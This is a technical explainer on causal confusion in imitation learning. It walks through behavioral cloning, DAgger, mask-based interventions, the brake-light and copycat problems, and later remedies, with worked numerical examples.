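# Teaching imitators which features of demonstrations are incidental and should not be copied

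## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves open

Imitation learning means learning a task from examples of someone else doing it. Engineers use it to train robots, driving programs and language models, and psychologists study the same ability in children. Imitation learning suits tasks that are easier to perform than to specify. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) give the example of robotic grasping, where showing a good grasp is simple but designing a numerical reward that leads a robot to grasp well can be hard.

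A demonstration is a recorded or observed example of an expert doing a task, offered for a learner to copy. The learner, human or machine, is called the imitator. Every demonstration contains more than the teacher means to pass on. A video of a hand picking up a cup also shows the tablecloth, and a cook may wipe her hands before she opens a jar. The tablecloth and the wiping are incidental features if they appear regularly but the teacher does not intend the learner to depend on them or reproduce them. The position of the cup and the turn of the lid are intended features.

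Imitators often confuse what causes an expert's action with what merely accompanies it. When a machine relies on the latter, researchers call this causal confusion. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it "a standing hazard of imitation learning". By their account, each known instance has needed either its own fix or burdensome repeated questions to the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works on another.

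### Copying as prediction

A policy is the rule by which a learner chooses an action from what it observes. Researchers write it π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, where the state is whatever the learner can observe at that moment. Behavioral cloning is the plainest way to get a policy from demonstrations. It treats them as a set D of state-action pairs and trains the policy, by ordinary supervised learning, to predict the expert's action from the state. Among the policies available, training looks for the one that will

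maximize Σ log π(a|s), summed over all pairs (s, a) in D.

If a policy gave probability 0.9 to the action that the expert took, that pair adds log 0.9, about −0.11, to the sum. If it gave only 0.1, the pair adds about −2.30. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) derives the formula from the probability of a whole demonstration, which is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and of the world's responses to them. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the terms for the world's responses drop out because they are the same for every policy. When the states are few enough to list, the best policy matches how often the expert took each action in each state. If the expert turned left on 7 of 10 visits to a junction, the clone turns left there with probability 0.7. The demonstrations give no frequencies to match at a junction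 that the expert never visited.

The sum has no term for the expert's reasons, so two policies that assign actions the same probabilities in the demonstrated states get the same score, even if one depends on the cup and the other on the tablecloth.

### Situations the expert never met

Once training ends, the learner's own actions affect what it observes next. If a cloned driver drifts slightly to the left, it soon has a view of the road that is missing from the training data, because the expert never drifted. Any such difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner encounters in use is called distribution shift. It can also result from a change in the environment, as when a robot is moved to a different kitchen.

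Small errors can add up quickly in this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a policy that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Over a task of T steps, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average, because one mistake may lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

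Foster and colleagues later softened this by proving that behavioral cloning with the logarithmic formula above can succeed with a number of demonstrations that grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Their result holds if the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the available policies include the expert's own, and the learner applies one rule at every time step. It also assumes that the learner works in the same environment as the expert, so it does not apply to the different kitchen.

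The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form the loop runs as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the resulting pairs of state and action form the dataset.
2. Behavioral cloning on the dataset produces a policy.
3. The policy performs the task and gets into whatever states its own actions lead to.
4. The expert says, for each of those states, what the right action would have been.
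5. These new pairs join the dataset, and the loop returns to step 2.

After several rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation. If the expert could recover quickly from any single wrong action, the expected extra loss now grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T². The loop can also help distinguish incidental features, because a clumsy policy reaches states where things that always occurred together under the expert's control no longer do, and the expert then labels those states. But these separations happen by accident, and the expert may have to label a great many states before the useful one occurs.

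### Seeing and setting

A more direct way to separate the features is to intervene, which means setting one factor deliberately, instead of just observing it, to find out what changes. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, explain the difference with visits to the doctor. Suppose that one person in ten in a town is ill, but eight in ten of those in the doctor's waiting room are. Seeing someone there is good evidence that they are ill. But sending a random resident there does not make them ill, so their chance of being ill stays at one in ten. In the usual notation, P(illness | visit) is 0.8 and P(illness | do(visit)) is 0.1, where "do" marks a value set by intervention.

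The corresponding question for an imitator is how the expert would act if someone changed one feature of the scene and left the rest alone. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) proved in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that, under mild assumptions, a learner that predicts the expert's response to every such change must have found the true causes of the expert's actions.

Recordings alone may not be enough to identify the causes of an expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues tried a standard statistical test on a version of MountainCar, a small control task, with two real causes of the expert's action and one nuisance variable. The test checks whether a variable still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. On its own, each variable carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits. Given the previous state and action, the two causes retained only 0.013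 and 0.019 bits and the nuisance variable 0.027, so the test would have dismissed all three, including the real causes. This happens because the previous state and action fully determine the present state in this task, so the present state adds no further information. Many realistic tasks are also partly deterministic.

A recording can also lack the intended feature. Schulte and Poupart describe an athlete whose health affects both the decision to shoot and the chance of scoring. The athlete knows about the injury, but a coach who learns from watching does not and may draw the wrong lesson about when to shoot.

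### Three meanings of "incidental"

So far "incidental" has mostly meant a cue in the input that does not cause the expert's choice. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as an equation. Let u be the shape and position of the object a robot should pick up, and v the background texture. The ideal policy satisfies P(a|u,v) = P(a|u), so once the object is known, the background makes no difference to the action a. If each object in the demonstrations always has the same background, the demonstrations can't show whether a policy meets this condition.

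"Incidental" can also describe a step that isn't needed to reach the goal. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*, use the example of someone who wipes her hands on a paper towel before opening a jar of peanut butter. A newcomer might think the wiping is part of the method. After watching her make several sandwiches, the newcomer may notice that she always turns the lid counter-clockwise but only sometimes wipes her hands.

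An incidental feature can also be a trait of the output that the teacher does not want. Suppose someone trains a language model on a clinic's answers to patients, and every answer ends with the clinic's telephone number. The clinic's staff included the number on purpose, and it was useful to them, but the teacher wants the model to learn only the medical content.

These meanings do not always coincide, and ritual is the clearest case. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* mentions clinking glasses before drinking, which does nothing for the drink. A guest who leaves it out as a needless step has still missed something the host meant. *An experimental examination of object-directed ritualized action in children across two cultures* (Kapitány, Davis and colleagues, 2018) describes two closely matched actions. In one, a person rubs a glass with a cloth. In the other, the person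 makes the same kind of movement in the air near the glass without touching it. In earlier online experiments, more than 1,300 adults watched films of such actions and tended to regard the glass that had received the gesture as special, though they did not think it had physically changed. Kapitány and colleagues did not find a matching preference in children, so the effect on how people value objects may be limited to adults. The gesture still shows that an action can be plainly deliberate and have no physical effect. According to *Religion and Morality*, the link between a ritual action and its goal cannot be given in physical terms even in principle, so studying the glass more closely would not explain the gesture.

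A feature can also cause the demonstrator's behavior and still be one that an imitator should not copy. If a courier drives too fast because his round is too long and he is late, his lateness causes his speed, but his employer does not want a driving program to speed when it is late. A cue that causes nothing, on the other hand, may be acceptable to use. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that tides and the brightness of the night vary together because the moon's phase drives both, so a model could predict tides from night light fairly well.

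Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on "spurious" correlations and found that only 12 defined them causally. Far more papers called a correlation spurious because it would fail on new data (126), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80) or was unlike what a person would use (53), and many gave more than one of these reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious usually depends on the developer's intention and rarely on a property of the data. This seems right for imitation, and it means that a learner may know every cause in a scene and still not know what to copy.

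### Five lamps and 31 rules

A small example shows how much a set of demonstrations can leave open. An expert stands before a panel of five lamps. The expert pulls a lever whenever all five are on and leaves it alone whenever all five are off. No other combination occurs.

Suppose the learner already knows that the expert pulls the lever exactly when every lamp in some set S is on. S could be lamp 3 alone, lamps 2 and 5, or all five lamps. Five lamps have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, and excluding the empty set, which would mean always pulling the lever, leaves 31 possible rules. All 31 fit every demonstration, so they get the same perfect score under behavioral cloning, and a thousand more demonstrations of the same kind would not rule any of them out.

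Now lamp 1 fails while the other four are on. If the expert still pulls the lever, lamp 1 is not in S, and 15 rules remain. If the expert does not, lamp 1 is in S, and 16 remain. Repeating the test with each lamp in turn identifies S. If the true set is lamps 2 and 5, the search goes like this:

| The only lamp off | What the expert does | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pulls the lever | 15 |
| 2 | leaves it alone | 8 |
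| 3 | pulls the lever | 4 |
| 4 | pulls the lever | 2 |
| 5 | leaves it alone | 1 |

No series of tests can guarantee identifying the rule in fewer than five, because four yes-or-no answers have only 16 possible patterns and there are 31 rules to tell apart.

The five tests suffice only because the learner knew the form of the rule. Without that knowledge, 2³⁰ rules, just over a billion, would fit the demonstrations, because each of the 30 combinations that never occurred could be assigned either "pull" or "leave". If the learner also knows that only one lamp matters, it starts with 5 rules instead of 31. A teacher can eliminate rules without any test by telling the learner, for example, "Lamps 3, 4 and 5 belong to another machine", which cuts the 31 rules to 3.

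So a learner in this position needs contrast, prior knowledge or a teacher's statement, and often a combination. Buchsbaum and colleagues modeled mathematically how a child might combine them. An adult performs actions A, B and C on a toy and it plays music, then performs D, B and C and it plays again. If the child has no prior preference, the model gives probability 0.28 each to copying just B and C or just C, and 0.21 to each full sequence. If the child expects few causes and few wasted movements from adults, copying B and then C becomes most likely, at 0.34, and copying C alone falls to 0.09. But if the toy stays silent after D, B and C, the model gives probability 1 to copying A, B and C under either set of expectations.

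Engineers can build prior knowledge into a machine by choosing what it observes. Guo and colleagues studied a small module that learns to correct a large robot model by training on moments when a human operator takes over. Its training target is the operator's action minus the large model's action. If the module also receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action and learn the operator's whole behavior from scratch, which is far too hard for a small module with few examples. They proved that training then amounts to plain behavioral cloning, whatever the amount of data. They therefore withheld the large model's action from the module.

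Which contrast is useful depends on which meaning of "incidental" is at issue. Changing the scene and watching the expert shows what causes the expert's choice, while leaving out a step and watching the result shows what the goal requires. Neither shows whether the teacher wants a given step or trait, so the learner also needs some sign from the teacher. A few words may be enough. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* reports that children copy inefficient actions more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it".

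Learners differ in what information they get about which features are incidental. A driving program that brakes because the brake light is on was trained on recordings in which the light and the braking always occurred together, so it had no examples of one without the other. Children who copy needless steps on a puzzle box can often see through its walls that the steps do nothing, but they have to guess why the adult performed them. Language models fine-tuned on examples with an unwanted trait may see that trait in every example, but they can also use a plain-language statement about it.

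## A driving program that brakes because the brake light is on

The best-known illustration of causal confusion compares two driving programs. De Haan and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and most later work on the problem starts from their paper. Program A learns by behavioral cloning from images that show the dashboard and the view through the windshield. Program B has the same network design and learns from the same recordings, but with the dashboard blacked out. Both learn to predict the driver's actions accurately, but only B drives well on the road.

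A dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake, and program A has learned to brake only when the light is on. Braking causes the light, so A has reversed cause and effect. If a pedestrian steps into the road while the car is cruising, the light is off, so A does not brake and the light stays off.

Program A receives more information than B but drives worse, which de Haan and colleagues call the give-away symptom of the problem. Developers can easily miss the problem because they usually measure a program's prediction error on recordings kept out of training, and the light and the braking go together in those recordings too.

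### Why the light predicts the braking

De Haan and colleagues explain the correlation with a diagram of causes. The present state has many parts, such as the pedestrian's position, the car's speed and the brake light. Arrows run to the driver's next action from the parts that cause it, but not from the others, which they call nuisance variables.

The previous state and action influence every part of the present state. Pressing the brake a moment ago turned the light on. The pedestrian who was in front of the car then is probably still there, so the driver brakes again. The light and the next press of the brake therefore share a cause, called a confounder, although the light doesn't affect the driver.

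The correlation between the brake light and the need to brake weakens once the program takes over the driving. In the recordings, an unlit brake light nearly always meant that the driver saw no reason to brake, but when the program drives, it may only mean that the program has failed to brake. An intervention would show that the light did not cause the human driver to brake. If someone wired the light to a switch and flipped it at random, the driver would still brake for pedestrians and ignore the light.

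### Five tasks with the previous action added

De Haan and colleagues studied the effect in a controlled setting by adding a nuisance variable to five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. The other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward.

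In the confounded version of each task, the learner also received the expert's previous action. For MountainCar and Hopper, this was an extra number in the list of inputs, and the learner had no information about which one it was. For the games, it was a small digit drawn on the screen. In the original version, random noise took the place of the extra number, and the game screens had no digit. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

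All the policies predicted the expert's held-out actions almost perfectly, but the confounded policies either needed many more demonstrations to earn as much reward as the original policies or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had a lower prediction error on held-out demonstrations than the original policy but earned less reward when it played, so a developer choosing between them by that error would have picked the worse player.

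The digit was artificial, but ordinary inputs can have the same effect. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) trained policies on unmodified Pong and found that the policies relied on the score at the top of the screen. These policies played poorly whether or not the score was visible, while policies trained with the score covered played well in both conditions.

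### One network for every mask

An engineer who knows which input causes the problem can remove it, for example by covering the dashboard. Guo and colleagues similarly withheld the large model's action from their correction module. With that design and two hours of human data, their robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%.

The method of de Haan and colleagues is for cases where nobody knows which input to remove. Each of n inputs either is a cause of the expert's action or is not, so there are 2ⁿ hypotheses. A mask G represents each hypothesis as a list of n ones and zeros, with a one for every input that counts as a cause. Training a separate network for each mask would take far too long, so they train one network f for all of them:

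π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

Here X is the list of inputs, and X ⊙ G multiplies each input by its entry in the mask, which sets the excluded inputs to zero. The network also receives G itself, so it can distinguish an excluded input from one that happens to be zero. At each training step, the program draws a mask uniformly at random and adjusts f to predict the expert's action from the inputs that remain. After training, choosing a mask selects one of 2ⁿ policies.

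De Haan and colleagues also tried a more elaborate version, which favored masks that fit the demonstrations well. It sped up the early part of the search on MountainCar but helped little or not at all on Hopper.

### Searching among the masks

Because recordings alone may not reveal the causes, the search relies on interventions, and de Haan and colleagues offer two kinds. One uses an expert who can answer questions:

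1. The learner acts in the environment with a mixture of all the policies, and the program records the states it gets into.
2. For each state, the program calculates how much the policies disagree. The measure is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between each policy's action probabilities and those of the mixture.
3. The expert gives the right action for the states with the most disagreement.
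4. The program scores masks by how well their policies predict the expert's answers.

A policy that depends on the brake light usually agrees with one that depends on the pedestrian. They disagree when a pedestrian is in the road and the light is off. The expert's answer for that state is therefore especially informative, but DAgger does not pick out such states.

The other kind of intervention needs no expert. The learner performs the whole task with one mask, and the program records the total reward. It doesn't need a reward for each step, but someone still has to be able to score a run, which can be hard, as in robotic grasping. The learner also has to run bad policies to find out that they are bad. Park and colleagues object that such runs can be dangerous and costly, which is a serious problem for a real car.

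Both kinds of search would be hopeless if every mask needed its own test. With 30 inputs there are over a billion masks. De Haan and colleagues therefore assume that each input adds a fixed amount to the score, whichever other inputs are present:

score(G) ≈ b + w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ

For 30 inputs, this leaves 31 numbers to estimate. After each trial run, the program fits the weights w to all the scores so far by linear regression. It then draws the next mask, including input i with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wᵢ/τ)). The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how often the search tries masks that look unpromising. At the end, the program keeps exactly the inputs with positive weights.

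### The search with three inputs

MountainCar is small enough to work through by hand. The confounded version has three inputs: the car's position, its velocity and the previous action. Position and velocity are the causes of the expert's action. Each time step costs one point, so a score closer to zero is better. Suppose that a run ends after 200 steps at most and that one run with each of the eight masks gives these scores, which are invented for the example:

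| Inputs the mask keeps | Score |
|---|---|
| none | −200 |
| position | −200 |
| previous action | −200 |
| position, previous action | −200 |
| velocity | −150 |
| velocity, previous action | −180 |
| position, velocity | −130 |
| all three | −180 |

Because every mask ran once, the fitted weight of an input is the average score with it minus the average score without it. For velocity this is −160 − (−200) = 40. For position it is −177.5 − (−182.5) = 5, and for the previous action it is −190 − (−170) = −20. The program correctly keeps position and velocity and drops the previous action.

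If the search continued at a temperature of 10, the next mask would include velocity with probability 0.98, position with probability 0.62 and the previous action with probability 0.12. This mask would be exactly right about 54% of the time. In practice, the program starts refitting long before it has tried every mask, and the scores are noisy.

The example also shows that a linear fit can undervalue inputs that help only in combination. Position improves the score by 20 points when velocity is present and the previous action is absent, and has no effect otherwise. Its weight is only 5, the average over all four cases, and a little noise could have made it negative.

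### How well the search worked

Trial runs gave the best results. On both MountainCar and Hopper, de Haan and colleagues' search found the right mask, and after tens of episodes its reward was close to that of policies trained without the previous action.

On Hopper they compared this with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which the learner practices in the environment until a classifier can no longer distinguish its runs from the expert's. GAIL did as well, but only after about 1,500 episodes of practice. Its learning curves were much the same with and without the previous action as an input, so it does not seem to suffer from causal confusion, which is plausible because it trains on the learner's own runs. On the Atari games GAIL never did better than chance.

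A few expert queries closed only part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper, and GAIL, with 1,500 episodes, did better on Hopper. But DAgger earned less reward with the same number of queries, and needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

On the Atari games, expert queries did not work at all. De Haan and colleagues believe this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward. In Pong, for instance, a policy could match the expert in nearly every frame and still miss the ball in the few frames that decide the point.

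The search using trial runs did improve on the confounded policy in all three games, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched a policy trained in the same way on screens without the digit. To see what the Pong mask had removed, de Haan and colleagues replaced the excluded inputs with random values and drew the resulting screens. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the digit changed or became unreadable. With a random mask of equal size, the ball and paddles changed too.

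The trial runs were essential to these results. Park and colleagues extended the set of confounded games to 27 and tested the method without letting it interact with the environment. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the method's median score was 36.2%, below the 44.1% of plain behavioral cloning.

Their own method reached 51.2%, also without interaction. It groups similar-looking parts of the screen, such as the paddles or the digit, and hides whole groups at random during training to keep the policy from depending on any one group. This reduces but does not eliminate the policy's dependence on the digit, because the digit is visible again when the policy plays.

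### Inputs that mix causes and nuisances

A mask can only keep or drop whole inputs, so the method works properly only if each input is either a cause or a nuisance, not a mixture of both. Researchers call such inputs disentangled.

De Haan and colleagues tested how much this matters by rotating the three inputs of MountainCar. After the rotation, each input was a blend of position, velocity and previous action. The new inputs contained exactly the same information as the old ones, but dropping any of them now removed some of the position and velocity as well, and keeping any of them let some of the previous action through. The search did worse with both kinds of intervention:

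| Intervention | Separate inputs | Rotated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trial runs | −137 | −145 |
| 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |

MountainCar's inputs are already separate variables, but a camera's pixels are not, since the same pixel may show part of the ball in one frame and part of the digit in the next. For the games, de Haan and colleagues used a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers from which it can redraw the image. Its training encourages the numbers to vary independently, in the hope that each will represent one thing on the screen. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. The compression lowered the reward somewhat even without the confusing digit.

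In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that images alone cannot guarantee such a separation. For example, if two independent factors, x and y, both follow the standard bell curve, then (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve, but each mixes x and y. A network that learns the mixed pair can account for the images just as well as one that learns x and y. Locatello and colleagues showed that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of independent factors with a probability density.

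The proof doesn't rule out success when the engineer makes further assumptions that happen to suit the data. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods including the β-VAE. A run's random starting point and settings mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no way to pick out the well-separated models without labels for the true factors.

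The weakest assumption in the 2019 method is therefore that the inputs can be separated. A digit that always appears in the same place on a simple game screen is about the easiest nuisance to separate. In a street scene, the engineer would need luck, labels or some other source of knowledge to separate the nuisances.

### Varying the starting state

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, found a way to choose the mask without querying the expert or using rewards. They intervene only by setting the state in which each demonstration starts, which engineers can often do.

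For the car, this could mean that an engineer starts many demonstrations at random distances from a pedestrian. The distance will correlate with how the driver brakes in the next few moments, but not with the brake light in the first image, because the driver has not yet had time to react. The program therefore masks the light.

The program keeps a factor extracted from the image if some state variable at the start, such as the distance, is statistically related both to that factor and to one of the expert's next few actions. Otherwise it masks the factor for the whole task. The test works only at the start, because later nearly all the variables share a common past and so are related to one another.

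Pfrommer and colleagues proved that, with enough demonstrations, the method never masks a true cause, though it may leave some nuisances unmasked. The proof assumes that the causes of the expert's actions stay the same over time and that the expert responds only to features that derive from the state. Pfrommer and colleagues also proved that random starting states never make the mask worse at removing nuisances, and in some systems make it better.

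Pfrommer and colleagues tried the method on two simulated tasks with the previous action drawn in a corner of the image. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the color of a small square showed the previous action. The β-VAE separated the square from the rest of the image, and the program masked it. In Reacher, where a jointed arm has to touch a target, the position of a red dot showed the previous action. In both tasks the masked policy did much better than plain behavioral cloning and came close to a policy trained with the corner covered by hand, although a gap remained on Reacher. They attribute the gap to imperfect separation by the β-VAE, and say the main limitation of their work is that it needs separable factors.

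### Attempts since 2025 to do without separated factors

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied random masks and the search by trial runs to a modern robot policy. It used the features of a standard image network without trying to separate them. In the simulation, one robot arm picks up a red cube and hands it to a second arm. Six other cubes were always in the same places during training and were removed for the test.

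| Policy | Success with the other cubes removed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 23% |
| Masked policy, mask chosen at random | 48% |
| Masked policy, mask chosen by trial runs | 82% |

With the other cubes present, the ordinary policy succeeded 89% of the time and the masked policy 96%. Much of the gain therefore came from training under random masks, and the search added the rest. When the ordinary policy was trained on scenes with varying numbers of extra cubes, it succeeded between 34% and 91% of the time, depending on how often the training scenes had only a few extra cubes, as the test scene did.

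Chen and colleagues argue that disentangled inputs are unnecessary, and they prove that a learner can recover the expert's rule even if the inputs influence one another. But this does not solve the problem with the rotated MountainCar inputs, where a single input carried both a cause and a nuisance, because no mask can split an input. Their robot may have avoided this problem because its image network produced 153,600 features, each tied to one cell of a grid over the image, so the red cube and the other cubes could mostly affect different features. Having so many features also makes the search harder, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can cover only a tiny part of the possible masks.

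*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) avoids the search by learning the mask together with the policy, through ordinary behavioral cloning. The mask is a table of weights, and the weights in each row must add up to one, so giving more weight to one input leaves less for the others. The method separates the inputs using the outlines of objects in the scene, which a pretrained image model can supply for a real robot. During training, the weights for the table and background shrank toward zero, while those for the robot's position and the object it had to move stayed high.

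Every policy that Parekh and colleagues compared, including their own, lost at least 45% of its performance in simulated tests with a different table and changing light. They think their own policy probably did so because it also received ordinary image features, which were not separated and still had small weights. They too describe the assumption of separable inputs as their core limitation.

Their method also seems poorly suited to the brake light. The distracting objects in their tests were placed at random, so they did not help predict the expert's action. The previous action in Pong did help, since the confounded policy had the lower prediction error. A mask trained only to reduce that error would probably keep the previous action.

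Another approach is to record where the expert looks. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of people playing 15 Atari games and driving in a simulator. During training, they penalized the network for high activity in parts of the image that the person had not looked at. This method doesn't require a list of separate factors, but the nuisance must be in a different part of the image from the things the expert watches. The expert must also consistently look away from the nuisance, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that people are sometimes distracted.

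On games with the previous action drawn on the screen, adding gaze raised scores by an average of 27.1% over plain behavioral cloning, compared with 11.3% for the method of Park and colleagues. Gaze did not recover all the lost points. In the game Qbert, drawing the previous action on the screen cut plain cloning's score from about 8,646 to 3,597, and adding gaze raised it to 5,840. In the driving simulator, gaze improved on plain cloning by about 8%, both on routes from the demonstrations and on new ones.

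Gaze shows which part of an image matters, but it doesn't show which moment matters. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method is not designed for confusion that arises over time, when an expert's successive actions are very similar.

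## A policy that repeats the expert's previous action

In most tasks, an expert does one thing for a while before switching to another, so a policy can predict the expert's actions well just by repeating the previous one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) called this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. De Haan and colleagues had deliberately added the previous action to the learner's input, but Wen and colleagues showed that the problem also arises without this addition, whenever the learner can work out the previous action from a few past observations.

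Engineers supply past observations because the learner needs at least two successive camera images to tell how fast the car ahead is moving. Unfortunately, those images also show how far the learner's own car has moved, and so whether the driver was braking or accelerating.

### Ninety-eight right answers out of 99

Suppose a demonstration at a traffic light lasts 100 steps. The driver brakes for 60 steps while the light is red, then accelerates for 40 after it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action can make 99 predictions, because the first step has no previous action. It gets 98 right and misses only step 61, when the driver switches to accelerating.

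When the policy drives the car, the previous action it sees is its own, not the expert's. If the car is stopped with the brake on, the policy brakes again at each step because it braked at the last one, so the car stays stopped even after the light turns green.

Behavioral cloning can give this policy a better score than one that would move off when the light turns green. If the copying policy gives probability 0.99 to repeating the last action, its score is 98 log 0.99 + log 0.01, or about −5.59. A policy that bases its actions on the light and gives probability 0.94 to the right action at every step scores lower, at 99 log 0.94, or about −6.13. Testing on held-out recordings would not reveal the problem, because drivers switch actions just as rarely in those.

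Wen and colleagues expect a policy to copy the expert's previous action when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its input. A policy that receives only the current image usually avoids this problem, but a single image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving.

### Cars with a memory and cars that stay put

Researchers noticed the symptoms in driving programs before they had a name for the problem. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies to drive in the video game GTA V. Both received overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions.

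| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove worse on all three measures. The collision counts varied a lot, with a spread of 5.72 around the higher figure and 2.55 around the lower.

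A car's current speed, like its past positions, can reveal the last action. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy that receives one camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. The policy needs the speed to judge whether to accelerate or brake. But in the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays still at the next moment, so the policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. It stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

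Researchers trained versions of a driving policy on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a simulator's autopilot. They counted the test drives that failed because the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. They attributed this to the additional hours mostly repeating common situations.

Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages it to notice visual signs of speed, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light, and to rely less on the measured speed. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still got stuck, and the researchers call the method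 "not a final solution".

A developer can also reduce inertia by making the car press the throttle more, but the car may then hit other cars. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues therefore measured both inertia failures and collisions in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021). Their method compresses overhead images into 128 factors and keeps those whose past values help predict the car's speed. Only two factors met this criterion. The method reduced inertia failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier methods. The selection is reliable only if the 128 factors include everything that influences the speed.

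### Predicting a policy from its own past

A car might stay stopped for reasons other than copying, so Wen and colleagues looked for more direct evidence. They used six simulated tasks in which a robot moves its joints, for example to walk, hop or reach. The learner received the joint positions from the two most recent time steps but no velocities.

For each task, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. The cloned policy's actions should be easier to predict than the expert's if it was copying, and they were in all six tasks. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. On Humanoid, it was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone.

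Across the six tasks, the clones whose actions were most predictable compared with the expert's also tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. The clones also failed in ways that looked like repeating the previous action. A two-legged walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some clones controlling the running robot HalfCheetah never started to move.

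Discarding the history would have been a poor remedy. In five of the six tasks, cloning from two observations earned more reward than cloning from one, though still far less than the expert.

### Removing only what the current action does not share

Wen and colleagues' remedy keeps the history but limits what the policy can learn from it. An encoder turns the two observations into a short list of numbers, e, and a decoder predicts the current action from e. During training, a third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from e. Training adjusts the encoder to make the decoder more accurate and the adversary less accurate.

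In this simple form, the method removes too much. The previous and current actions are usually almost the same, so an encoder that hides all information about one also hides most of the information about the other. Giving the adversary the current action as well solves this. Information in e that the current action already provides then doesn't improve the adversary's predictions, so training doesn't push the encoder to remove it. Wen and colleagues call this a target-conditioned adversary.

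In the traffic light example, the previous action carries 0.97 bits of information over the 99 predictions, where a fair coin toss carries one bit. Given the current action, only 0.07 of those bits are new, because the two actions differ at a single step. The simple adversary pushes the encoder to remove all 0.97 bits, including 0.90 that would help the decoder, while the target-conditioned adversary pushes it to remove only the 0.07.

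Those 0.07 bits make copying possible. At step 61 the current action is "accelerate". If e contains "the last action was braking", the adversary predicts the previous action correctly and the encoder is penalized, whereas "the light is green" gives the adversary no new information about that action.

The complete method also adds noise to e and charges a small cost for each bit that passes through it, which is known as an information bottleneck. The encoder and decoder minimize

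error in predicting aₜ + λ × (information in e) − α × (adversary's error in predicting aₜ₋₁ from e and aₜ),

where aₜ is the current action, aₜ₋₁ is the previous one, and λ and α set the weight of each term. The adversary meanwhile trains to make its own error as small as possible. After training, only the encoder and decoder remain.

### What the adversary gained

Wen and colleagues compared average rewards per run. DAgger, which collects the expert's actions in states the learner visits, used 100 or 1,000 expert queries, except on Humanoid, where it used 100,000 or 500,000.

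| Task | Cloning, one observation | Cloning, two observations | Adversary and bottleneck | DAgger, fewer queries | DAgger, more queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2090 | 2240 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 978 | 1120 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 688 | 812 | 4963 |
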